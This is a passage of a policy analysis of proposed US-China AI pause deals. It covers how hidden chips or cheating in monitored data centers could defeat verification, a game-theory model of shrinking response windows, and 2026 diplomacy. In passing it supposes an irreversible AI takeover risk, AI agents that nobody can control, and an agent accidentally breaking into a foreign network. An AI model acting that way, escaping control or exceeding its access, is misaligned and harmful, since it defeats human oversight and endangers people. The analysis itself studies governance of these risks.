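That could happen sooner than the authors hope. The hidden project in the example has 3 million chips, so it would need algorithms 33 times as efficient to match what 100 million chips could do when the deal began. That would take about five years if efficiency doubles every year, or about ten if regulators halve the pace.

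One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion thought researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm that could make AI superhuman on modest hardware. The authors replied that Plan A includes serious efforts to slow such research. Publishing everything is meant to help, since a company has less reason to look for a better method if its competitors get it immediately. But a podcast host reported that Dean had conceded that slowing the research would have to depend mostly on regulation.

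Another reader doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. He imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a training method that makes its AI smoother to use. The American regulator has 200 staff, who also handle complaints about other issues, such as biased models and a data center harming fish. It takes them months to work out that the method also makes the AI smarter. By then, companies in several countries have copied the method, and no president wants a diplomatic crisis over it.

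The participant who feared a published breakthrough wanted to restrict AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances, and to put Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another reader replied that both governments would then learn of any very efficient algorithm, and each could run it secretly. Fewer parties with hidden chips would have the algorithm than if it were published, but they would include the two governments most able to hide chips.

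A secret project could also save time by stealing a finished model or by training its own on a legal model's answers. Larsen lists both as problems that need more research. In the scenario, the two countries quickly become confident that they can prevent theft and start raising the ceiling in January 2030. If they were not confident, he says, they could stay paused until they were.

### Cheating inside the audited data centers

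The estimate of a decade applies only to hidden chips. A government might instead try to defeat the monitoring devices in its own whitesites, where it would have far more compute.

Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks cheating in the open sites becomes more dangerous every year under Plan A. If each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, one that would have taken a year at the start of the deal in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster). So although growth in compute puts a small hidden project further behind, it would also leave less time to respond to cheating in the open sites, and a delay of even a few days could be too long.

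The threatened punishment might also come too late. Davidson points out that a cheater could copy its new models and research to another site before its rival destroyed the data centers. It might also send troops to defend the data centers. To keep the cheater from soon rebuilding, the rival would then have to destroy the chip factories and robots as well, which by that stage would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

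China would have a particular reason to hesitate before carrying out its threat if the United States cheated. It would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much, so it might prefer to race. Davidson gives the scenario's split of compute in 2040 as 35 percent for the United States, 20 percent for China and 45 percent for everyone else. Each country also stores some chips out of its rival's reach, and these are divided as the world's compute was before the deal, with 80 percent American and 8 percent Chinese.

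Davidson would do the opposite at first, stopping the construction of chips and factories and letting algorithms improve slowly. If the deal failed, there would be much less compute to misuse. Larsen agrees that a version based on limiting compute would be easier to enforce. Davidson thinks the main drawback is that adding chips is probably a safer way to make AI more capable, because companies can then run very large models whose reasoning people can read. The other is that better algorithms are more likely than chips to reach secret projects.

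A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion wanted to go further than Plan A and dismantle the chip factories, along with the machines needed to build new ones. One author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 hidden chips might gain a great deal in a world that had given up advanced computing. The same project would gain little in a world full of legal AI. The choice between the plans therefore depends partly on whether hidden sites or declared ones are harder to police.

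### Reading the evidence

Even with good monitoring, people must judge what it finds. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* praises how the plan handles what inspectors can count, but points out that somebody must decide whether a gap in the figures is an accounting error or the first sign of a secret project.

The estimate for hidden chips already depends on such a judgment, because it covers what China could divert without leaving *unambiguous* evidence. Suppose honest mistakes usually leave 1 percent of a country's chips unaccounted for. A country that hides 1 percent and keeps perfect records of the rest would look the same as an honest one. Inspectors who treated every gap of that size as a breach would catch the cheater but also accuse the honest country. Under Plan A, an accusation could end with the destruction of both countries' data centers.

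*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on the plan, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. Radar stations can detect a missile attack, and both sides know it. Evidence that an AI project had become dangerous would be more like the verdict of a panel of experts who often disagree. A government would doubt that its rival would carry out the threat in response to a real danger, and worry that it might do so for some other reason. For instance, if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by provoking the destruction of both countries' chips.

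Friedman adds that nuclear forces deter partly because they can survive an attack, whereas data centers placed within a rival's reach cannot. In a crisis, each government might be tempted to strike or seize the other's data centers before losing its own.

### Who would gain

Plan A addresses the fear of being cheated much more fully than the fear of an uneven bargain. Friedman thinks this is its central political problem. The plan gives Chinese companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which makes it attractive in Beijing and hard to accept in Washington. A deal that kept the American lead would be more attractive in Washington but hard to accept in Beijing, because Chinese leaders would see it as a way to hold their country back.

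Grieco's formula applies to both versions. Suppose avoiding a disaster is worth 10 to each country compared with having no deal, and ending the American lead takes 4 from the United States and gives 4 to China. The United States then gains 6 and China gains 14. The deal is therefore worth 6 − 8k to the United States, which should refuse if k is above 0.75. If the terms favored the United States by the same amount, China should refuse above the same value of k.

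*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also doubts that China would feel any need for a deal. It puts the American lead in AI at about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies. An AI Futures Project author replied that the side falling behind will generally have more reason to want a deal, so the United States would become more interested if China caught up. That is reasonable, but both governments must want a deal at the same time, which may be most likely when neither can tell who would win.

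Friedman thinks Chinese leaders might also fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI under international supervision. An American president would face Congress, the courts and the companies that own the data centers. Canada and Mongolia would have their own demands. Friedman would start with narrower measures that governments could reverse, such as advance notifications and limited inspections of civilian data centers.

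### Settling disputes

The deal also lacks a procedure for deciding what the ceiling should allow. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, the two bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

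*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that international agreements are supposed to replace this sort of contest with rules, as the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes does. Without rules, either government might end up threatening to destroy the other's data centers over an ordinary disagreement. The critic suspects that rules would be hard to agree on, because one power would tend to reject a tie-breaking procedure that the other accepted. The author who replied said the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better idea, but thought open research and the threat of destruction would still improve on the present situation.

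The essay's last objection is about privacy. In the scenario, almost all business and politics depend on AI, and the monitoring devices would give governments physical access to nearly everything people ask it. The plan reserves some computing for services that do not keep users' data, but a government could drop that protection without breaking the part of the deal its rival cares about. The author conceded this but thought surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a complete halt. The author added that the deal would still work if a much larger share of AI use were private.

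## November 2026: a model in which the time to respond runs out

Plan A would hold AI at the level of top human experts for about five years, while both countries kept adding chips. If one started a secret project during that pause, the other would have to find it and respond before it succeeded. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled how much time the other country would have to do this and how that time changes. In the main example, an agreement that works at the start stops working after about 19 months, even if neither country has cheated.

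### Catching a leader that has stopped

The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is picking up what the leader has already worked out. Its own research closes a roughly fixed amount of the gap each month. Diffusion closes a fixed *share* of the remaining gap, so it slows as the follower gets closer.

Suppose the follower's own research closes 3.4 percent of the original gap each month, and diffusion closes 13.2 percent of whatever gap remains. The follower then starts by closing 16.6 percent of the gap a month, and at that speed it would reach the leader's present position in six months. But if the leader stops, the follower closes only 69 percent of the gap in the first six months, because there is less left to copy as the gap shrinks, and it needs another six months to close the rest.

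In general, if G is the gap, a is the follower's own research and δ is the share that diffusion closes each month, a halted leader stays ahead for

ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months, which is 12 in this example. The full model also lets research speed up as AI improves and compute grows. Diffusion then closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start.

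The six-month and 12-month figures come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, since much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms. The six-month figure fits Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The 12-month figure is much harder to check because no leader has ever halted. The estimate of how much diffusion contributes depends heavily on both figures. If catching up takes 12 months, a four-month lead implies that diffusion supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress, compared with 58 percent for an eight-month lead.

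A leader that paused alone would therefore have a year at most. Slowing down without stopping can also raise the risk. In one simulation, the chance of a global catastrophe rises from 80 to 97 percent when the leader limits its own monthly risk while the follower races. The limit slows the leader most at the end, when AI is most dangerous, and gives a less careful follower time to catch up.

### The price of deterrence

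Joint restraint avoids this problem but brings back the temptation to cheat. In Gan's game, each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at another 4. The two split control evenly if both pause or both race, and a country that breaks out alone takes all of it. The chance of disaster is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. In the usual notation,

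C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race.

Now let monitors turn up proof of a secret project at an average rate of m findings a month. If the response window is D months, the chance that they find something in time is 1 − e^(−mD). The other country then resumes development, which leaves both in a race. To deter cheating, this chance has to reach the detection threshold derived earlier, (T − C) / (T − R), which requires

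m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / D

With these payoffs the logarithm is ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383. A 12-month window therefore requires an average of 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months. That gives a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater within the year, which is enough to deter cheating because getting caught would lower a cheater's payoff by 1.5, while success would raise it by only 0.7.

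Monitoring at this level is meant to deter cheating, but a country that attempts a breakout anyway still succeeds 68 percent of the time. That should worry a government whose rival may be overconfident about keeping secrets or may value a lead more than the game assumes. Cutting the success rate to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring.

Neither country would pay for that much. If each unit of monitoring costs a country η, it will sign only if the bill is no larger than what it gains over a race:

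m ≤ (C − R) / η

In the example η is 27, so the limit is 1.5 / 27, or 0.056 findings a month. At the start, deterrence reduces each country's payoff by 0.86 to 1.64, well above the 1.0 it would get from racing. But even if both countries accepted the largest reduction they were willing to, about half of all attempted breakouts would succeed.

Monitoring also does not guarantee cooperation. It turns the game into something like a trust dilemma, in which each country cooperates only if it expects the other to comply.

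### The clock

During the pause both countries stop improving their AI, so the gap between them stays the same, but their stocks of chips keep growing. The model assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. A secret project that starts two years into the pause therefore has 16 times as much compute as one that starts at the beginning, does its own research four times as fast, and needs much less time to reach the leader's frozen position. The window to respond shrinks by only about half, because diffusion does not speed up with compute.

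| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country, so by month 24 both would rather race than accept enough monitoring to deter cheating. The two limits on m meet at month 18.9, when the window is 0.383 / 0.056, or 6.89 months. After that, monitors could still deter cheating, but both governments would prefer a race to the amount of monitoring required.

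A treaty that set a fixed standard for detection could fail without anyone noticing. Suppose it required monitors to find any secret project within a year, which is adequate on the first day. If the follower cheated at month 12 and the monitors found the project ten months later, they would have met the standard, but the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month before the discovery. The leader would be less safe than before even if inspectors correctly reported that the gap between the two countries had not changed.

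Compute has been growing more slowly than the model assumes. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is doubling about every nine months. By a rough calculation, if the whole stock doubled at that rate, the last workable date would move from month 18.9 to about month 26. That is still less than half the length of Plan A's five-year pause.

### What moves the date

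Gan also varies the other assumptions one at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
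| The follower's own research is 27 percent as fast as the leader's, instead of 13 | 8.0 |
| The follower's own research is 42 percent as fast | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research | Never works |

Cheaper monitoring has the largest benefit. The model stops applying at 31.8 months because the example's pause lasts 36 months, and beyond that point the pause would end before a cheater could catch up.

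Safety research makes the agreement worth more. In the basic version, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the treaty commits it to match the leader, the simulated risk over a 36-month pause falls by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Applying the same cut to the game's 10 percent risk raises C to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and both sides will pay for more monitoring, so the agreement can work with a window of 5.44 months. Someone would also have to verify the safety research, but there is still a benefit as long as this adds no more than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

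The figures for more equal rivals are less encouraging. A follower that relies on copying slows down as it approaches a halted leader, but one with strong research of its own does not. If such a follower had as much compute as the leader and was six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example.

This matters because the follower in the main example is very weak, doing only as much research of its own as a country could with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. If both countries devoted the same share to research and used it equally well, China's own research would run at about 37 percent of the American speed. The agreement would then last between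 two and a half and eight months. National totals are a crude guide, since much American compute serves customers, but they suggest that 18.9 months is optimistic for these two countries.

If the two countries had equally capable AI, any secret advance would immediately put the cheater ahead, and under the model's original rule no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. So for this case the model varies how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, an agreement never works. If it takes 12 months, the agreement works until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

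The leader might cheat too. The main example fixes the follower's time to respond at 12 months, which is hard to justify when the leader's compute is also growing. If that time shrinks as well, and a 12-month advance by the leader is decisive, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

### When resuming is too dangerous

All of this assumes that a country that catches its rival cheating will resume development. In the basic game it will, because R is larger than S. Resuming gives it a 60 percent chance of surviving with half the control, which is worth 1.2. Resuming also reduces the country's payoff by another 0.6 for development and another 0.2 for added risk to survival, or 0.8 in total.

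With the other numbers unchanged, if a race carries more than about a 53 percent chance of disaster, the injured country would rather stay behind than race. Its threat to resume is then not credible, as in the game of Chicken. The cheater loses nothing by being caught, so even perfect monitoring cannot deter it.

The risks in the scenario that the model draws on are worse than that. For the sake of example, AI Futures Project supposes that full-speed development would carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. In Gan's simulation, that rises to 80 percent when two countries race. At first, nothing in the model can hold the agreement together, including monitoring. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a later race less deadly, and after 6.1 months the threat to resume racing becomes believable. If the agreement survives until then, it works until month 10.4.

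If full-speed development carries a much smaller risk, 25 percent, the threat is believable from the first day, but the two countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement lasts only a few days. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 5.3 months.

The deadly case depends on how dangerous a single secret project would be. In the basic game, a government that put this risk above 34 percent would not want to cheat even if it were sure of getting away with it. Katzke and Futerman expect informed governments to think this way, and if they are right, the empty threat does little harm. The danger arises when a government thinks its own secret project would be fairly safe and knows that its rival is too frightened of a race to respond.

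### How much weight the dates can bear

The time to respond runs out because compute grows, but the date when it runs out depends on values that Gan chose for illustration and says no evidence can guide. For instance, if each country valued strategic control at 6 instead of 4, the critical window would rise to 8.6 months and the agreement would fail after about a year.

The model also counts a breakout as successful once the follower passes the leader's frozen position. Yet in the simulation, a leader that notices nothing and restarts on schedule after 36 months still finishes first, at month 39.6, because the follower has nobody left to copy and its own research is slow. A temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it, for example to disarm its rival. People who share James Fearon's doubts about that should think the window is considerably longer.

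Monitors in the model never accuse an honest country. Suppose there were a 10 percent chance that a false alarm would turn an honest pause into a race. That would lower the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.35, and the agreement would fail around month 8.

The monitoring cost covers only resources, not the risk that inspectors might learn a country's secrets. In the main example, an agreement is impossible from the start if the unit cost rises above 47. Adding a security cost about three quarters as large as the resource cost would push it past that threshold, and for military data centers the security cost could easily be larger.

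The model treats each review date as a separate game, in which a country decides once whether to cheat and cannot stop partway. Less monitoring might be enough if the two governments expected to renew the agreement many times, but the model doesn't calculate how much less.

### Keeping the window open

A treaty could compensate for the shrinking time to respond by tightening its detection standard over time or by scheduling an earlier end to the pause, as Gan suggests. It could also stop the growth of compute. A secret project that started in the third year would then have no more chips than one that started in the first, and the time to respond would stay the same. This supports Tom Davidson's idea of stopping building chips and factories at the start of a deal like Plan A.

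Another approach is to choose the window first and derive the limit from it. *AI breakout time*, an essay from September 2026, takes this idea from the former nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. It proposes capping AI at a level from which a well-funded team would need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. The margin is wide because AI progress is hard to forecast, and an apparent three-year window might turn out to be one year. If someone leaked a better algorithm, the authority in charge would lower the cap or reduce the number of chips anyone could hold.

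Under the formula for equal rivals, a cap set two years short of a decisive breakout would keep an agreement workable for about 31 months, and a cap set three years short for about 46, provided the pause lasted that long. But by the essay's estimate, AI was only one or two years from fully improving itself in September 2026, so a cap that low would mean destroying existing models, including GPT-6. A government could not easily prove that it had deleted every copy. A cheater could also start from models that anyone can download, and Epoch AI finds that in cybersecurity the best of these are only six to seven months behind the leading closed models.

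## 2025 to December 2026: what Washington and Beijing have said and agreed

Neither Washington nor Beijing has shown interest in a pause like the one Gan modeled. Officials on both sides have publicly given reasons that only partly match the fears scholars attribute to them.

### American reasons

Vice President JD Vance came closest to voicing a fear of being left exposed. Asked in a 2025 interview about pausing AI, he wondered whether China would pause too. He was worried about a rival openly continuing development, and an agreement that both governments could check would largely address that worry.

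In September 2026, reporters asked President Trump about Amodei's recent call, backed by Sam Altman and Elon Musk, for the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He also complained that people were "bringing up things that won't happen". *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed* (Chitwood, 2026) reports that he said the next day that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

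Wanting to stay ahead is a concern about relative gains. Dismissing the warnings is a different reason, and it could explain the refusal by itself. In the earlier example for Plan A, the United States valued its lead at 4 and avoiding a disaster at 10. A president who thinks a disaster very unlikely might value avoiding it at only 3, and should then refuse the deal even without caring about China's gains. This view seems fairly common in Trump's circle. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, finds that Trump and his allies dismiss the safety concerns as overblown or self-serving.

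American officials also object to international authority itself. The United States rejected centralized global governance of AI at the United Nations in September 2025. A year later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not drift toward global governance and that Washington rejects "a globalist scheme of control" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, though he granted that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. These objections would apply to an IAEA for AI even if China had no AI industry. They apply less clearly to a two-country deal that each side monitors with its own satellites, as in SALT I.

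### Chinese reasons

Chinese leaders sound more open to rules. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Chinese experts have gone further. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February, but she no longer speaks for the government.

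On September 24, the day Xi came to the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). But Xi said the same day that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took as a sign of some openness to boundaries.

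Trump was partly right about China, though. Ten days earlier Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, had called the American debate about AI's dangers "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance. After the summit he said that China wanted the UN to have a central role in a fairer system. None of these statements includes a commitment to cap training or admit foreign inspectors. A government could describe almost any policy as keeping AI under human control.

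Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reports that American calls for a slowdown also came across in China as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Trump thinks slowing down would give that lead away. Both could be right, because there is more than one way to slow down and each government may be assuming the version that hurts it. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and neither country copies the other. If both work at half speed, China needs 14 months instead of seven to reach the present American level, so the lead lasts twice as long. If both stop at a fixed ceiling, China reaches it seven months after the United States and the lead is gone.

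### The September summit

The two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, the discussion turned to politics and trade. Later that year Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that little else followed.

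After Trump visited China in May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The White House had not yet formally announced the dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks. In the talks before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for a way for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security.

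After Xi's state visit ended on September 25, the White House published its list of results as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government published its own through Xinhua as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
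| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both leaders agree to say "super intelligence" | Nothing |
| Limits on AI development | None | None |

The two texts agree in substance. The main difference is the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI, which Xinhua continued to avoid when reporting Xi's words. AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list, between drug enforcement and the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta.

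Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would have to tell the other. Still, if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, a prompt call might keep Beijing from treating it as an attack. But the call would also reveal something about what the agent could do, so even this small step involves the trade-off between transparency and security. A government running a secret project would have every reason not to call, so the channel gives much less warning than the advance declarations of training runs that Daley proposes.

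Later talks may be more ambitious. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Bessent has suggested discussing responses to AI agents that nobody can control and ways to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities from spreading to non-state groups. These subjects are promising because both countries would lose if a terrorist group gained such capabilities, so they have less reason to quarrel over who benefits more.

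The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), though the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make the relationship's stability last.

### Human control of military decisions

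Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described the understanding in two ways: humans should take part in *any* military decision that AI makes, and AI should not act by itself in *major* military actions. The first version would cover a small drone choosing a target, but the second probably would not.

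The Chinese account of the meeting is vaguer still. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026) says Xi wants the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. It doesn't mention a military agreement, a November session of the dialogue, or progress on the incident channel. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

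If Beijing confirms Bessent's account, the understanding would extend the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons to a much wider range of military operations. Compliance would be very hard to verify, because an outside observer cannot tell whether an officer weighed a decision or just approved what the computer proposed. Both leaders may want to comply anyway, since neither has much to gain from a machine that can start a war without permission. The situation therefore looks closer to a trust dilemma than to a prisoner's dilemma.

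Bessent insisted that the understanding had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. He evidently saw no conflict between limiting how armies use AI and competing without restriction to build it. The Shenzhen understanding is therefore poor evidence that either government would accept limits on training.

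### Chips and copied models

Each government can cite something the other is doing now as a reason for distrust. Beijing complains that American export controls on chips constrain its companies. Chinese analysts watched Trump's May visit for signs of a change. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai recounts speculation over whether Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, would join the delegation. He boarded the president's plane during a refueling stop in Alaska.

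Even so, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing time. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they tried to build their own chips.

These measures make it easier for Beijing to dismiss American talk of a joint slowdown, even though most of the people calling for a slowdown are not the ones restricting chips. They may also make a later agreement harder to check. A country that has to smuggle chips has a reason to hide them, and declaring them would mean admitting to the smuggling.

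In September 2026 an American government advisory accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Chinese officials have defended the practice. The accusation is weak evidence about how China would treat a binding limit, because the two governments have no agreement against distillation. It is more relevant to relative gains. An official who thinks China advances mostly by copying, as the follower does in Gan's main example, will see any arrangement that reveals more to Chinese inspectors as another chance for China to copy. Brookings lists chip controls and Chinese access to American models among the questions the two sides need to address for their talks to go well.

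### Explanations for the lack of a limit

The public record supports several explanations, and they can all be partly true.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing ground to the rival | Trump wants to keep the lead, and people in China suspect a slowdown would preserve it | Xi has called for shared rules |
| Fear of secret cheating | Vance asked whether China would pause too | Trump gave other reasons in September 2026 |
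| Disbelief in the danger | Trump spoke of "things that won't happen", and Guo of "fear-mongering" | Both governments agreed to talk about risks and set up an incident channel |
| Commercial interest | The first AI session was part of trade talks | Washington gives up chip sales to China |
| Dislike of international authority | Kratsios and Trump reject global rules | China wants a central role for the UN |

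The commercial explanation deserves some weight. China's Commerce Ministry reported on the first session (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)), and an American Treasury secretary has been the main public voice on the talks. Trump has also kept supporting new data centers in an election year, while politicians in both parties back away from them. But if Washington cared only about sales, it would let Nvidia sell China its best chips. Its restrictions on those sales make more sense if it is willing to lose money to keep its lead.

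The explanations for US opposition to binding limits with the best direct support are the wish to stay ahead and disbelief in the danger, since Trump gave both reasons himself. The fear of secret cheating is mostly scholars' inference. It could still matter, because a government that has already ruled out a limit has no reason to raise concerns publicly about verifying one. Chinese statements are too general to support a confident ranking of the explanations for Beijing's position.

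The agreements of 2026 do little to show whether relative-gains fears or expected secret cheating explains the lack of binding limits. A dialogue and a telephone line are shallow agreements, in the terms used by Downs and colleagues, because they require neither side to give up its lead, its sales or many of its secrets. A government might therefore accept them whichever explanation is true.

A concrete offer would reveal more, such as a Chinese proposal that both countries halve the rate at which they build very large data centers. Satellites could check much of this, and the United States would stay ahead in computing power. If Washington still refused, fear of cheating or of losing the lead would seem a less likely explanation, and disbelief, commercial interests or dislike of outside rules would seem more likely. Neither government has made such an offer in its public summit statements.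 Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where their main unfinished business appears to be tariffs.
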